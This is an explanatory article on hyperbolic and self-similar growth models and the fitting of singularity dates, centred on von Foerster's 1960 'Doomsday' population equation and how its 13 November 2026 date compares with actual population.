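# Hyperbolic and self-similar models of technological acceleration, and their use in forecasting

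## How growth that speeds up differs from exponential growth

Hyperbolic and self-similar models of technological acceleration are mathematical models of growth in which each doubling of a quantity takes less time than the one before. Researchers have fitted them to world population, world economic output, lists of turning points in history and, more recently, the abilities of AI systems. In many of these models, the curve reaches infinity in a particular year, which some of the best-known fits put between 2026 and the 2050s. Hardly anybody expects population or output ever to become infinite, but people disagree about what the date means and whether the curve is any guide to the years before it.

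### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity's growth rate is its proportional increase per unit of time, and its doubling time is the time it takes to double. In exponential growth, both stay constant. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by the computer scientist Ed Felten of Princeton CITP, gives the examples of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3% a year, which doubles in about 23. Under the rule of thumb called Moore's law, computing capacity doubles every 18 months, or grows by about 60% a year. Over fifty years, that makes 33 doublings, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase, but the growth is still exponential because every doubling takes the same time.

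Growth is superexponential when the growth rate rises. The doubling time then shrinks, and the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. In everyday speech, "exponential" covers both exponential and superexponential growth, which is unfortunate because some superexponential curves, but no exponential ones, reach infinity at a finite date.

### One equation, two kinds of growth

Most of the models in this field are versions of a single equation:

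dx/dt = k x^p

The equation dx/dt = k x^p describes the growth of a quantity x, where k is a positive constant and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate per unit of x, k x^(p-1). If p is 1, this rate equals k at every size. The solution is then the exponential x = x_0 e^(kt), where x_0 is the starting value, and its doubling time is about 0.69/k.

If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with the size of the quantity. Collecting the x terms on one side and integrating gives

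x^(-(p-1)) = x_0^(-(p-1)) - (p-1) k t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line, and at some date it hits zero. At that moment x is infinite. This date is the singularity date, t_c, and the solution in terms of it is

x = [(p-1) k (t_c - t)]^(-1/(p-1))

In hyperbolic growth, x is proportional to (t_c - t)^(-1/(p-1)), which means it varies inversely with a power of the time left before t_c. Its relative growth rate is 1/((p-1)(t_c - t)), which depends only on the exponent p and the time left.

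Any exponent p above 1 produces a singularity in finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n, set k and the starting value to 1, and got the solution (n/(n-t))^n, which is infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. Moravec had been surprised that even 2 was enough. With real data, a curve whose exponent is just above 1 is hard to tell from an exponential early on. After one unit of time, the exponential has reached 2.72 and the curve with exponent 1.01 has reached 2.73.

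The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) make the same point about the exponent in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They add that the equation alone does not determine t_c, the date of the singularity, which also depends on the quantity's starting value. With p = 2, doubling the starting population halves the time until t_c.

### A worked example

Take p = 2, k = 1/100 and a starting value of 1, and measure time in years. The solution is

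x = 100/(100 - t)

The quantity reaches 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75, 8 in year 87.5 and 100 in year 99. The first three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, while the growth rate rises from 1% a year at the start to 8% a year in year 87.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doubling times add up to exactly 100 years, and the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 100.

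An exponential that doubles every 50 years is ahead of the hyperbola for the first 50 years. In year 25 it stands at 1.41 and the hyperbola at 1.33. By year 87.5 the exponential has reached only about 3.4, while the hyperbola has reached 8, and in year 100 the exponential reaches 4. An observer with data from only the first 50 years would have little reason to suspect that the hyperbola, then the lower curve, would grow explosively.

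### Self-similarity and the straight line

Each doubling in the example uses up half of the time left. The same holds for every hyperbolic curve, with a fraction that depends on the exponent: 1 - 2^(-(p-1)), which is half for p = 2, about 29% for p = 1.5 and 75% for p = 3. This is what "self-similar" means here. Count time backwards from t_c, and the last ten years look just like the last thousand after a change of units. (Log-periodic curves, which some authors fit to historical turning points, repeat themselves only at certain scales.)

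Self-similarity also gives the models their most persuasive picture. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

log x = constant - (1/(p-1)) log(t_c - t)

Hyperbolic growth is a straight line on a chart of the logarithm of the quantity against the logarithm of the time remaining until the curve reaches infinity. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) plots the value of the world economy's annual output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. On ordinary axes, the series stays nearly flat for most of the period and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where exponential growth would be straight, it still bends sharply upward. When Roodman also spaces 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 equally along the horizontal axis, the points fall close to a line.

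The last chart depends heavily on the choice of 2047, a year Roodman had already estimated by fitting a growth model to the same series. The axis is therefore based on the model's own result. The worked example shows how a different date bends the line. Plotted against the time left before year 100, the curve 100/(100 - t) has a slope with a constant size of 1. Plotted against the time left before year 120, its slope is 1.2 at the start, 1.4 in year 50 and 3 in year 90, so the line curves upward near the end. An exponential never becomes quite straight on such a chart, but a date far enough in the future makes it nearly straight.

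With real data, the bend away from a straight line can be hard to see. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population against the time left before 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three charts showed the recent acceleration, though later dates fit recent centuries better and early centuries worse. A straight line on this kind of chart is therefore evidence for hyperbolic growth only if there is an independent reason for choosing the date.

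### Telling the curves apart

Five curves recur in the literature. In the table, log is the natural logarithm and K is the ceiling of the logistic curve.

| Curve | dx/dt | Doubling time | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | k | Twice as long with each doubling | Finite at every date |
| Exponential | k x | Constant | Finite at every date |
| Double exponential | k x (1 + log x) | Halves at regular intervals, never reaches zero | Finite at every date |
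| Hyperbolic | k x^p, with p above 1 | Shrinks by the same factor with each doubling, to zero at t_c | Infinite at t_c |
| Logistic | r x (K - x) | Nearly constant at first, then longer; no doubling once x passes K/2 | Levels off at K |

The double exponential is the curve people most often mistake for a hyperbola. Its growth rate rises exponentially, so its doubling time halves at fixed intervals, say every ten years, but never reaches zero. In a hyperbola, the intervals between halvings also shrink.

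A small change in an equation can determine whether superexponential growth reaches infinity in finite time, which is called a singularity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives two equations that differ only by a square. If the growth rate of a quantity x is 1 + log x, then x follows exp(e^t - 1), a double exponential that stays finite. If the growth rate is 1 + (log x)^2, x follows exp(tan t), which reaches infinity at t = 1.57. When both start from 1, the double exponential is larger at t = 1, at 5.6 against 4.7. By t = 1.5 it has reached 33, while the other curve has passed a million. Telling the two kinds of growth apart may therefore require data from very near the time of the singularity.

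Growth that will later level off is also hard to distinguish from exponential growth in early data. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) shows this with the formula exp[t/(1 + γt)]. The curve is exponential when γ = 0, levels off at a finite limit when γ = 1, and goes to infinity as t approaches 1 when γ = -1. The last two resemble the logistic and hyperbolic curves in the table but are different functions. At t = 0.1 the three values are 1.105, 1.095 and 1.118, so a measurement error of a few per cent would hide which curve the growth is following.

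### Two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or no longer smooth, for instance because it becomes infinite, as 1/x does at zero. A technological singularity, by contrast, is a supposed event in history. The phrase goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann that Stanislaw Ulam recounted in 1958. They had discussed accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human affairs. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a still better machine, which does the same in turn.

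In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) joined the two ideas. He described the singularity as the point at which "our old models must be discarded", and thought the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause it. Without such intelligence, he thought, rapid progress would yield only a glut of technical riches. He expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, based on trends in computer hardware rather than an equation that becomes infinite.

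Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the term "singularity", used it in yet another way. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, it means a future period in which technology changes so fast that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He explains the word with a graph of 1/x, but the growth in his own argument is exponential or double exponential, and he grants that growth rates "remain finite". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he writes that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". An exponential has no special moment, since the "knee" at which it seems to turn upward moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. Kurzweil therefore has to choose a date by judging how much change would count as a rupture, whereas a hyperbola's t_c comes from fitting the curve to the data.

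Neither a mathematical singularity nor a technological one implies the other. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate and still transforms the world when it passes the human level. Conversely, in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population without assuming intelligent machines. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use, and only one of them, infinite progress in finite time, involves a mathematical singularity. Sandberg adds that few if any writers find that one plausible, yet some critics dismiss the other eight as if they depended on it. According to AISafety.info, AI alignment researchers no longer use the word "singularity" much.

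It is easy to confuse whether growth can speed up with whether it can become infinite, as Felten does in a Princeton CITP post. He rejects a literal singularity because it would need doubling times that fall to zero, and then adds that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano has the stronger argument about the history, but the two agree that growth won't become infinite, since Christiano expects growth rates to stop rising at some point.

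### Why the infinity is not a forecast

Physicists regularly meet infinities in their equations and have a standard way to interpret them. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that signal a coming change of regime. Their example is a spinning coin coming to rest. In the ideal equations it completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but in practice the motion speeds up only until air drag and contact with the table stop it. In their account, friction and finite size limit the peak but do not undo the acceleration that led to it. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* similarly calls von Foerster's population curve "inappropriate in the vicinity" of t_c.

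Roodman points to a more specific flaw. A differential equation lets every gain feed back into growth instantly, but inventions take time to spread, and "time lags forestall infinities". If the quantity in the worked example grows by the same rule but its gains feed back only once every ten years, it is about 6 in year 100, when the smooth curve becomes infinite. It passes 390 in year 140 and 16,000 in year 150. The lag removes the singularity but only postpones the explosion, by half a century.

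Some growth theorists reject the equation because it reaches infinity at a finite date. The economist Robert Solow, whom Roodman quotes, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Sandberg describes economists who turned this objection into a rule that knowledge must not become infinite at any finite date, and must not have been zero at any finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 breaks the first condition and an exponent below 1 breaks the second, so only exact exponential growth meets both. Sandberg answers that a growth model need not hold for all time, and that its fit to the past and present is a better test than its behaviour at the extremes. That seems right, since the rule would also forbid straight-line growth, which reaches zero at some past date, and nobody rejects straight-line models for that reason.

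## The 1960 population equation and its date of 13 November 2026

The best-known singularity date comes from world population. In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday*, a short paper by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Mora and Amiot. *Doomsday* fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive, so the whole forecast can now be compared with what happened.

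### Why more people might mean faster growth

The 1960 paper begins with the equation for exponential growth, *dN/dt = aN*, where *N* is the number of people and *a*, which the paper calls productivity, is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that *a* decreases as a population becomes denser, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. If *a* decreases linearly as *N* rises, the result is the logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

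People differ, the authors argued, because they communicate. Creatures that cannot communicate well compete with one another, and one's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, and once everybody is closely enough linked, the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition plays better, so a should rise with N. (Later theorists give a more specific reason, which is that more people produce more inventions.)

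To turn this into mathematics, the authors set a = a_0 N^(1/k), where a_0 and k are constants to estimate from the data. Growth then follows dN/dt = a_0 N^(1 + 1/k), a hyperbolic equation with growth exponent p = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t_c - t)^k

so their k is the power of the time left, and K sets the scale. The coalition argument supports only the direction of the effect. Many other rising functions of N would satisfy it equally well, and the authors themselves called their choice tentative.

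### The fit

The authors gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after throwing out those that seemed merely to copy one another. A least-squares fit gave them three numbers:

- t_c = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009
- K = 1.79 × 10^11, plus or minus 0.14 × 10^11

The root mean square deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 per cent. Because k is close to 1, the formula gives a world population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The growth exponent p is about 2.01, almost the same as in the worked example with p = 2.

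The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, which looks like a slip, because its general formula, 1 - 2^(-1/k), gives 0.50. By the formula, the next doubling after 1960, with 67 years to go, would have taken about 34 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives about 30 years, which matches the printed 0.445.

To show how stable the date was, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" claimed that Charlemagne, using the equation and the population evidence of his day, could have dated the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put the margin in 1960 at about 10 years.

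This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before t_c, so an error of 300 years is roughly a quarter of the time left. The error is also about a quarter for Elizabeth, about 13 per cent for Napoleon and about 15 per cent for 1960. Most of the apparent gain in precision comes from the date getting closer. No singularity had happened, so the authors measured the errors against a date they had just fitted to the full series. At best, the errors show that the early and late data are compatible with one curve. The authors also chose that curve after seeing how the series continued, whereas a forecaster in Charlemagne's time would have had only the early data.

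They also reassured readers that the forecast extended only 4 per cent beyond the evidence, since it added 67 years to two millennia. The extrapolation is far larger when measured in doublings, because the formula's population doubles fewer than five times between year 1 and 1958 but infinitely many times between 1958 and t_c.

The equation also breaks down in the distant past. Run backwards, it reaches a population of one, which the paper jokingly calls a "hypothetical Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimated date for the beginning of the universe.

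### A joke date and a serious proposal

The exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that 13 November was chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The decimal in 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the error of 5.5 years either way gives a range from 2021 to 2032.

Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician before he emigrated, kept a straight face about the paper's humor. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through his papers and found that he and his coauthors had first planned to have humanity "choke" to death. In the published version, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". Even von Foerster was confused by the deadpan when *Science* sent him a letter it planned to print. He took it for an attack and wrote a withering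 rebuttal, then had to revise it at the last minute when he learned that the letter was a joke.

The paper ends with a more serious proposal. Von Foerster and his co-authors replied to pessimists who feared famine that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would probably do so for at least three more. They saw crowding as the remaining danger and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. In 1960 this meant roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They listed legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the methods others had suggested, and added that emigration into space would help only if nobody could come back. MacEachern points out that the paper leaves open whether they had birth control or coercion in mind. TIME reported that same year that von Foerster did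 not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

The paper's subtitle also makes the forecast of a singularity conditional on growth continuing in the pattern of the previous two thousand years. The outcome can therefore show how long that pattern lasted, but not that the authors' expectations were wrong.

### The forecast and the outcome

The table compares the formula's values for 1 January of each year with United Nations mid-year estimates. The last column gives the growth rate that the formula implies.

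| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

For thirty years the formula stayed within about 12 per cent of the United Nations estimates. By 2020 it gave more than three times the United Nations estimate, and for the first day of 2026 it gives about 205 billion people.

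People date the equation's failure differently depending on what they measure. The actual growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper. But world population fell below the curve only in about 1993, according to MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says population was still above the curve at the halfway point, which he puts in 1994. The two accounts barely conflict, since the formula and the United Nations series cross at about the end of 1993.

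The gap of almost three decades arises because a population total reflects accumulated past growth. For most of the 1960s the world's population grew faster than the formula predicted, so it rose above the curve. When the demographer Keyfitz (1977) wrote in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that the world was passing 4 billion, the formula gave about 3.7 billion. He added that at the current rate population would double twice by 2050, which works out at about 1.9% a year. The formula's growth rate had by then reached 2% and was still rising. From the mid-1970s population therefore grew more slowly than the curve, but the curve did not catch up until the 1990s.

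The formula's early success is much less impressive when its growth rates are compared with the real ones. From 1960 to 1990 world population grew by an average of 1.9% a year, and the formula's average was 2.0%. Because these averages were close, the formula's total for 1990 was close to the real one, even though its growth rate nearly doubled over the period while the real rate rose, peaked and fell. Constant growth of 1.9% a year would have matched the 1990 total at least as well.

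### The critics and the later checks

Objections began within months. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two batches of letters that *Science* printed in 1961. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, group the complaints into three: the forecast of extinction was bizarre, no model justified the equation, and its simplicity was suspicious. The first complaint is mostly mistaken, because the subtitle makes the forecast conditional. The second is stronger, because the coalition argument does not lead to this particular equation or explain why couples would keep having as many children as before.

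Von Foerster and his co-authors replied in 1962 with *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. By that standard the 1960 curve is a projection. Its usefulness depends on how likely its assumptions are, and the assumption that growth would continue as before soon proved false.

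For a long time, checks against actual population supported the formula. James Serrin's *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* appeared in *Science* in 1975, and Stuart Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* followed in 1987. The world population reached 5 billion that year, ahead of the formula's 4.7 billion. But by then the growth rate had been falling for two decades, while the formula required it to rise every year.

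### The verdicts of 2026

As the date approached, *Science* published a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster, replied on 5 November with *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). Rocha grants that Birchenall recognises the model's novelty, early successes and eventual failure, but thinks Birchenall missed the irony. Rocha argues that von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolating a fixed model is hopeless when the system can adapt, and to urge people to limit population before the planet's finite resources limited it.

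The 1960 text supports the second of these aims better than the first. The authors plainly wanted deliberate control of population, but they expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for three more generations, and they expected a control mechanism to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. They did not predict that growth would slow by itself. Rocha's fuller account is based partly on conversations with von Foerster years later.

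Cohen gave the plainest explanation of the failure when he told Gibbs, in *Newsweek*, that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, in which births minus deaths depend only on population size, but less fair to the paper, whose last page is about persuading or compelling people to have fewer children. According to Mapping Ignorance, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut von Foerster and his co-authors had called for. MacEachern, also in *Newsweek*, doubted that they ever believed in the date and thought its theatricality had kept people interested in the analysis.

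### Refitting the curve

Population estimates now go back to 10,000 BCE, and they do not support a single hyperbola over two thousand years. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues estimate that world population stayed at about 200 million for more than five centuries around the time of the Roman Empire. The 1960 formula gives a lower population that was growing, rising from 95 million in year 1 to about 126 million in the year 500.

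In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) finds that population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, taking about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then sped up gently, following dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where T and C are constants. The first term produces exponential growth while the population N is small, and the second hyperbolic growth once it is large. Had this stage continued, its singularity would have come in the year 3130, and about 0.8 billion people would be alive today. Around 1700, the data turn sharply upward onto a faster curve of the same kind, with its singularity in 2030.

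Yakovenko finds this date by plotting 1/N against time, which for k = 1 gives a straight line that falls to zero at t_c. Unlike the chart with a logarithmic time axis, this plot does not require choosing t_c in advance, but it does require fixing the power at 1. That choice affects the date, because a higher power goes with a later t_c. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette got powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 when they set t_c at 2030, 2040 and 2050.

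He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing a straight-line relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a larger population would burn more fuel whatever caused its growth. His two fitted curves cross in 1693, before Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, but such a crossing cannot date the change that precisely.

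Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues test the growth rate directly. In hyperbolic growth, the inverse of the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero at t_c. Using 206 smoothed data points, they find roughly constant growth from 1100 to 1680, then hyperbolic growth with t_c at about 2026. The hyperbolic pattern is fairly disturbed until 1790 and clean from then until about 1966. After 1966 the growth rate falls steadily, and population rises only slightly faster than a straight line. Yakovenko, who looks at total population, dates the departure from the hyperbola to after 2000. The two results are compatible, as are the dates 1966 and 1993, because a change in the growth rate takes decades to show in the total.

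Both refits keep the hyperbola for roughly three centuries and place its singularity close to the 1960 date. They are better evidence of a real episode of accelerating growth than the original fit, because they use more data and allow for other kinds of growth before and after. They also make the curve less useful for forecasting. If population has moved from one kind of growth to another several times, a good fit within one period does not show when that period will end.

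A more general equation has the same difficulty. In *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) make the growth rate an exponential function of population, exp(Ky)/τ, where y is population and τ is a constant. When K is positive, growth speeds up and reaches infinity in finite time, and von Foerster's hyperbola appears as an approximation. When K is negative, the growth rate falls as population rises. To match history, however, K has to switch from 0.072 to -0.032 around 1970, and Zaccone and Trachenko take that switch from the data. Before 1970, the same equation would have predicted a singularity, possibly as early as 2053.

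The refits have also produced new dated forecasts. Zaccone and Trachenko describe a scenario in which population halves by 2064, but it assumes that a crisis suddenly imposes a limit of 2 billion people. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. His data contain no decline; he predicts one because the function he chose to round off the hyperbola is nearly symmetrical about its peak. His figure for 2023 was already 8.06 billion, and if population kept growing at the recent pace of roughly 70 million a year, it would pass his maximum well before 2030. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths by age, expected in 2024 that population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

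## Fitting and testing a singularity date

Von Foerster's fit put a margin of 5.5 years on its date, and some later fits to population data have moved the date by decades. Estimating t_c requires extrapolating a curve beyond the data. Many curves that match the past almost equally well give different dates, so even an excellent fit can produce a nearly worthless estimate of t_c.

### From data to a date

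Fitting a hyperbola x = A/(t_c - t)^q means finding the scale A, the date t_c and the power q, which equals 1/(p-1).

The simplest method, which Yakovenko used for population, assumes that q is 1, fits a straight line to 1/x and extends it to zero. Volcanologists and engineers apply it to rates of ground movement or cracking, which often accelerate before an eruption or a collapse. *Pseudoprospective forecasting of failure time* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the plot of 1/x bends if q is not 1. The straight line then gives a biased date, and the bias is worst early on, when a warning would be most useful.

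Least squares can estimate all three numbers at once by minimising the sum of the squared errors. The result depends on the scale used to measure the errors. In the original units, a 10 per cent miss at a value of 100 counts ten thousand times as much as a 10 per cent miss at a value of 1, so the last few points determine the fit. In logarithms, the two misses count equally. Reciprocals give most weight to the small early values. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, tested the straight-line method on synthetic data, laboratory experiments and volcanoes. The method's assumptions about errors did not match the data, and its forecasts were biased and imprecise. A regression that allowed for the actual pattern of errors came closer to the true failure time.

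A single best-fit date does not show how much worse other dates fit. Researchers who study stock market bubbles have developed a way to measure this. Their model has seven parameters and includes oscillations that quicken towards t_c, the most likely time of a crash. The price stays finite at t_c, but its growth rate becomes infinite. In *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2011) fix t_c at one date, fit the other parameters, record the error, and repeat for other dates. Plotting the error against t_c gives a narrow valley if the data determine the date well and a wide, flat one if they do not. A second plot shows the best-fitting exponent for each date. They also warn that a fitting procedure always returns some result, even when it is unreliable.

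Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, call earlier estimates of the singularity date t_c "in general quite unstable" and replace the single date with an interval. The interval contains every date that makes the observed prices nearly as likely as the best-fitting date does, after a correction for uncertainty in the other parameters. If two separate ranges of dates fit well, they treat them as rival scenarios. The interval is an improvement on a single date, but it still assumes the model is correct, so it can't give the probability that there is a singularity at all.

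### Four data points and five curves

Data can reveal very little about t_c, as the curve 100/(100 - t), with t_c = 100, shows. In years 0, 20, 40 and 60, its values are 1, 1.25, 1.67 and 2.5. An exponential through the first and last points gives 1, 1.36, 1.84 and 2.5, so measurement errors of about 10 per cent can hide the difference. An exponential that need not pass through the endpoints can stay within 6 per cent of all four values. Yet by year 90 the hyperbola has reached 10, while the exponential through the endpoints has reached only about 4.

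The reciprocal plot does not clearly distinguish the two curves either. The hyperbola's reciprocals are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which fall on a straight line that reaches zero in year 100. The exponential's are 1, 0.74, 0.54 and 0.4, which bend only slightly, and a least-squares line through them reaches zero in year 97. Anyone who assumed the exponential data were hyperbolic would therefore get almost the same singularity date, even though exponential growth has no singularity.

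Other hyperbolas also pass through the same endpoints:

| Curve | Power q | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 | Year 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t_c = 80 | 0.66 | 1.21 | 1.58 | 2.5 | Past the singularity |
| t_c = 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 10 |
| t_c = 150 | 1.79 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| t_c = 200 | 2.57 | 1.31 | 1.77 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Exponential | None | 1.36 | 1.84 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

A hyperbola's growth rate is q/(t_c - t), so a higher power q can offset a later date t_c. The data mostly determine the growth rate around the middle of the series, which is about 1.3 to 1.5 per cent a year for every curve in the table. Doubling both q and the time left until t_c leaves that rate unchanged. As t_c moves towards infinity and q rises in proportion, the hyperbola approaches an exponential, which is the limiting case of the same family.

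Fixing the power q makes the date look much more certain than it is. With q held at 1, a 10 per cent error in the last of the four values moves t_c only to about year 96 or year 106. With q free, errors of less than 7 per cent at the two middle points allow any date from year 80 to year 200.

### The trade-off in real data

Johansen and Sornette fitted power laws to population, output and stock indices. They called the direct fit "highly degenerate", because it gave many solutions whose typical errors differed by at most a few per cent. They therefore fixed the singularity date, t_c, in advance and fitted only the power. This gives a unique answer for each date, but the date itself is assumed. For the logarithm of the S&P stock index, the power rose from 1.10 with t_c at 2040 to 1.40 with t_c at 2060.

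When they left the date free in a more elaborate fit to 210 years of the Dow Jones index, the three best solutions had t_c at 2053, 2046 and 2067, and their typical errors differed by less than 0.3 per cent. They preferred 2053 partly because its other parameters looked most like those from earlier crashes, which is a judgement about plausibility that cannot be confirmed from the index.

The tutorial *End of the world in 2026?* makes the same point with world population, finding a "reasonably nice fit" with t_c at 2100 and a power of 1.17. But that curve grows at only 0.8 per cent a year in 1960, less than half the real rate, so checking growth rates as well as totals would rule it out.

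In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) measured how uncertain the estimated crash date remains even when the model is true. They generated 1,000 artificial series from the bubble model and added noise like that of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash. The average estimate settled on the true date about 60 trading days before the crash. But a forecaster has only one series, and for a single series the standard deviation of the estimate was about half the time left. The 95 per cent range therefore ran from the present day to a date twice as far away as the true one.

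Brée and colleagues call such models "sloppy", meaning that large changes in some combinations of parameters barely affect the fit. The date of the singularity was among the sloppiest parameters in the crashes they fitted. Removing the oscillations made the date slightly less precise, so the imprecision comes from fitting a curve that has a singularity, not from the oscillations. They chose the 1987 crash because the model fits it unusually well, and they expected worse results for other crashes.

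### Why a high R-squared proves little

R-squared is the share of a series' variation that a fitted curve accounts for. Nearly any rising curve has a high R-squared when fitted to a series that rises throughout. In the example, the line fitted to the exponential's reciprocals has an R-squared of 0.98, although the data are not hyperbolic.

The score also ignores the order of the errors. A wrong curve typically runs above the data for a long stretch and then below them, so neighbouring errors resemble each other. In a comment on researcher Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman explains that if a model is a curve plus an error term with no specified behaviour, "every model then fits", including a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline. If the errors are supposed to be independent, a long run of them in one direction is evidence against the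 curve. When errors are correlated, a hundred data points may also hold only as much information as ten.

Only the points closest to t_c could distinguish the curves, and there are usually few of them. Sornette and Johansen (2001) note in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that estimates of a power law are very sensitive to noise and to how far the data lie from t_c. In the table above, the hyperbolas with t_c at 100 and at 200 differ by 6 per cent in year 40 and by a factor of two in year 90.

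Researchers can also choose where a series starts. The bubble model is supposed to be fitted from the lowest price since the previous crash. Brée and colleagues report that an earlier study of eight Hang Seng bubbles moved the start later in half of them. A start date picked after looking at the fit acts as another free parameter, which R-squared doesn't account for.

Estimates of ancient populations may partly reflect the kinds of curve that are later fitted to them. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) examines a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones that many economists use. McEvedy and Jones defended their figure for the year 1 partly because it fitted the exponentially rising curve that "everyone agrees" describes population growth. They gave 35 per cent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000.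 Garfinkel traced the economist Michael Kremer's widely used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Fitting a curve to such figures partly recovers what their compilers assumed. McEvedy and Jones assumed exponential growth, so the compilers' assumptions don't always favour a hyperbola, but the smoothing raises R-squared for any smooth curve.

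### Comparing curves and checking forecasts

A fairer test fits several curves to the same data and measures their errors in the same way. If a researcher fits a hyperbola in levels and an exponential in logarithms, then sums both sets of errors in levels, the exponential will look worse than it is. The test should also include curves that level off. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the growth rate in the population equation by a factor that falls to zero at a maximum population, and finds that several sets of parameters fit reasonably well.

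The comparison also needs a penalty for extra parameters, since a hyperbola has one more than an exponential and includes the exponential as a limiting case. A common choice is the Akaike information criterion, N log(S/N) plus 2 for each parameter, where N is the number of points, S is the sum of squared errors, and a lower score is better. With 20 points, the hyperbola's S must be about 10 per cent lower than the exponential's for the hyperbola to score better. If the errors are correlated and the 20 points hold only as much information as 5 independent ones, it must be about a third lower.

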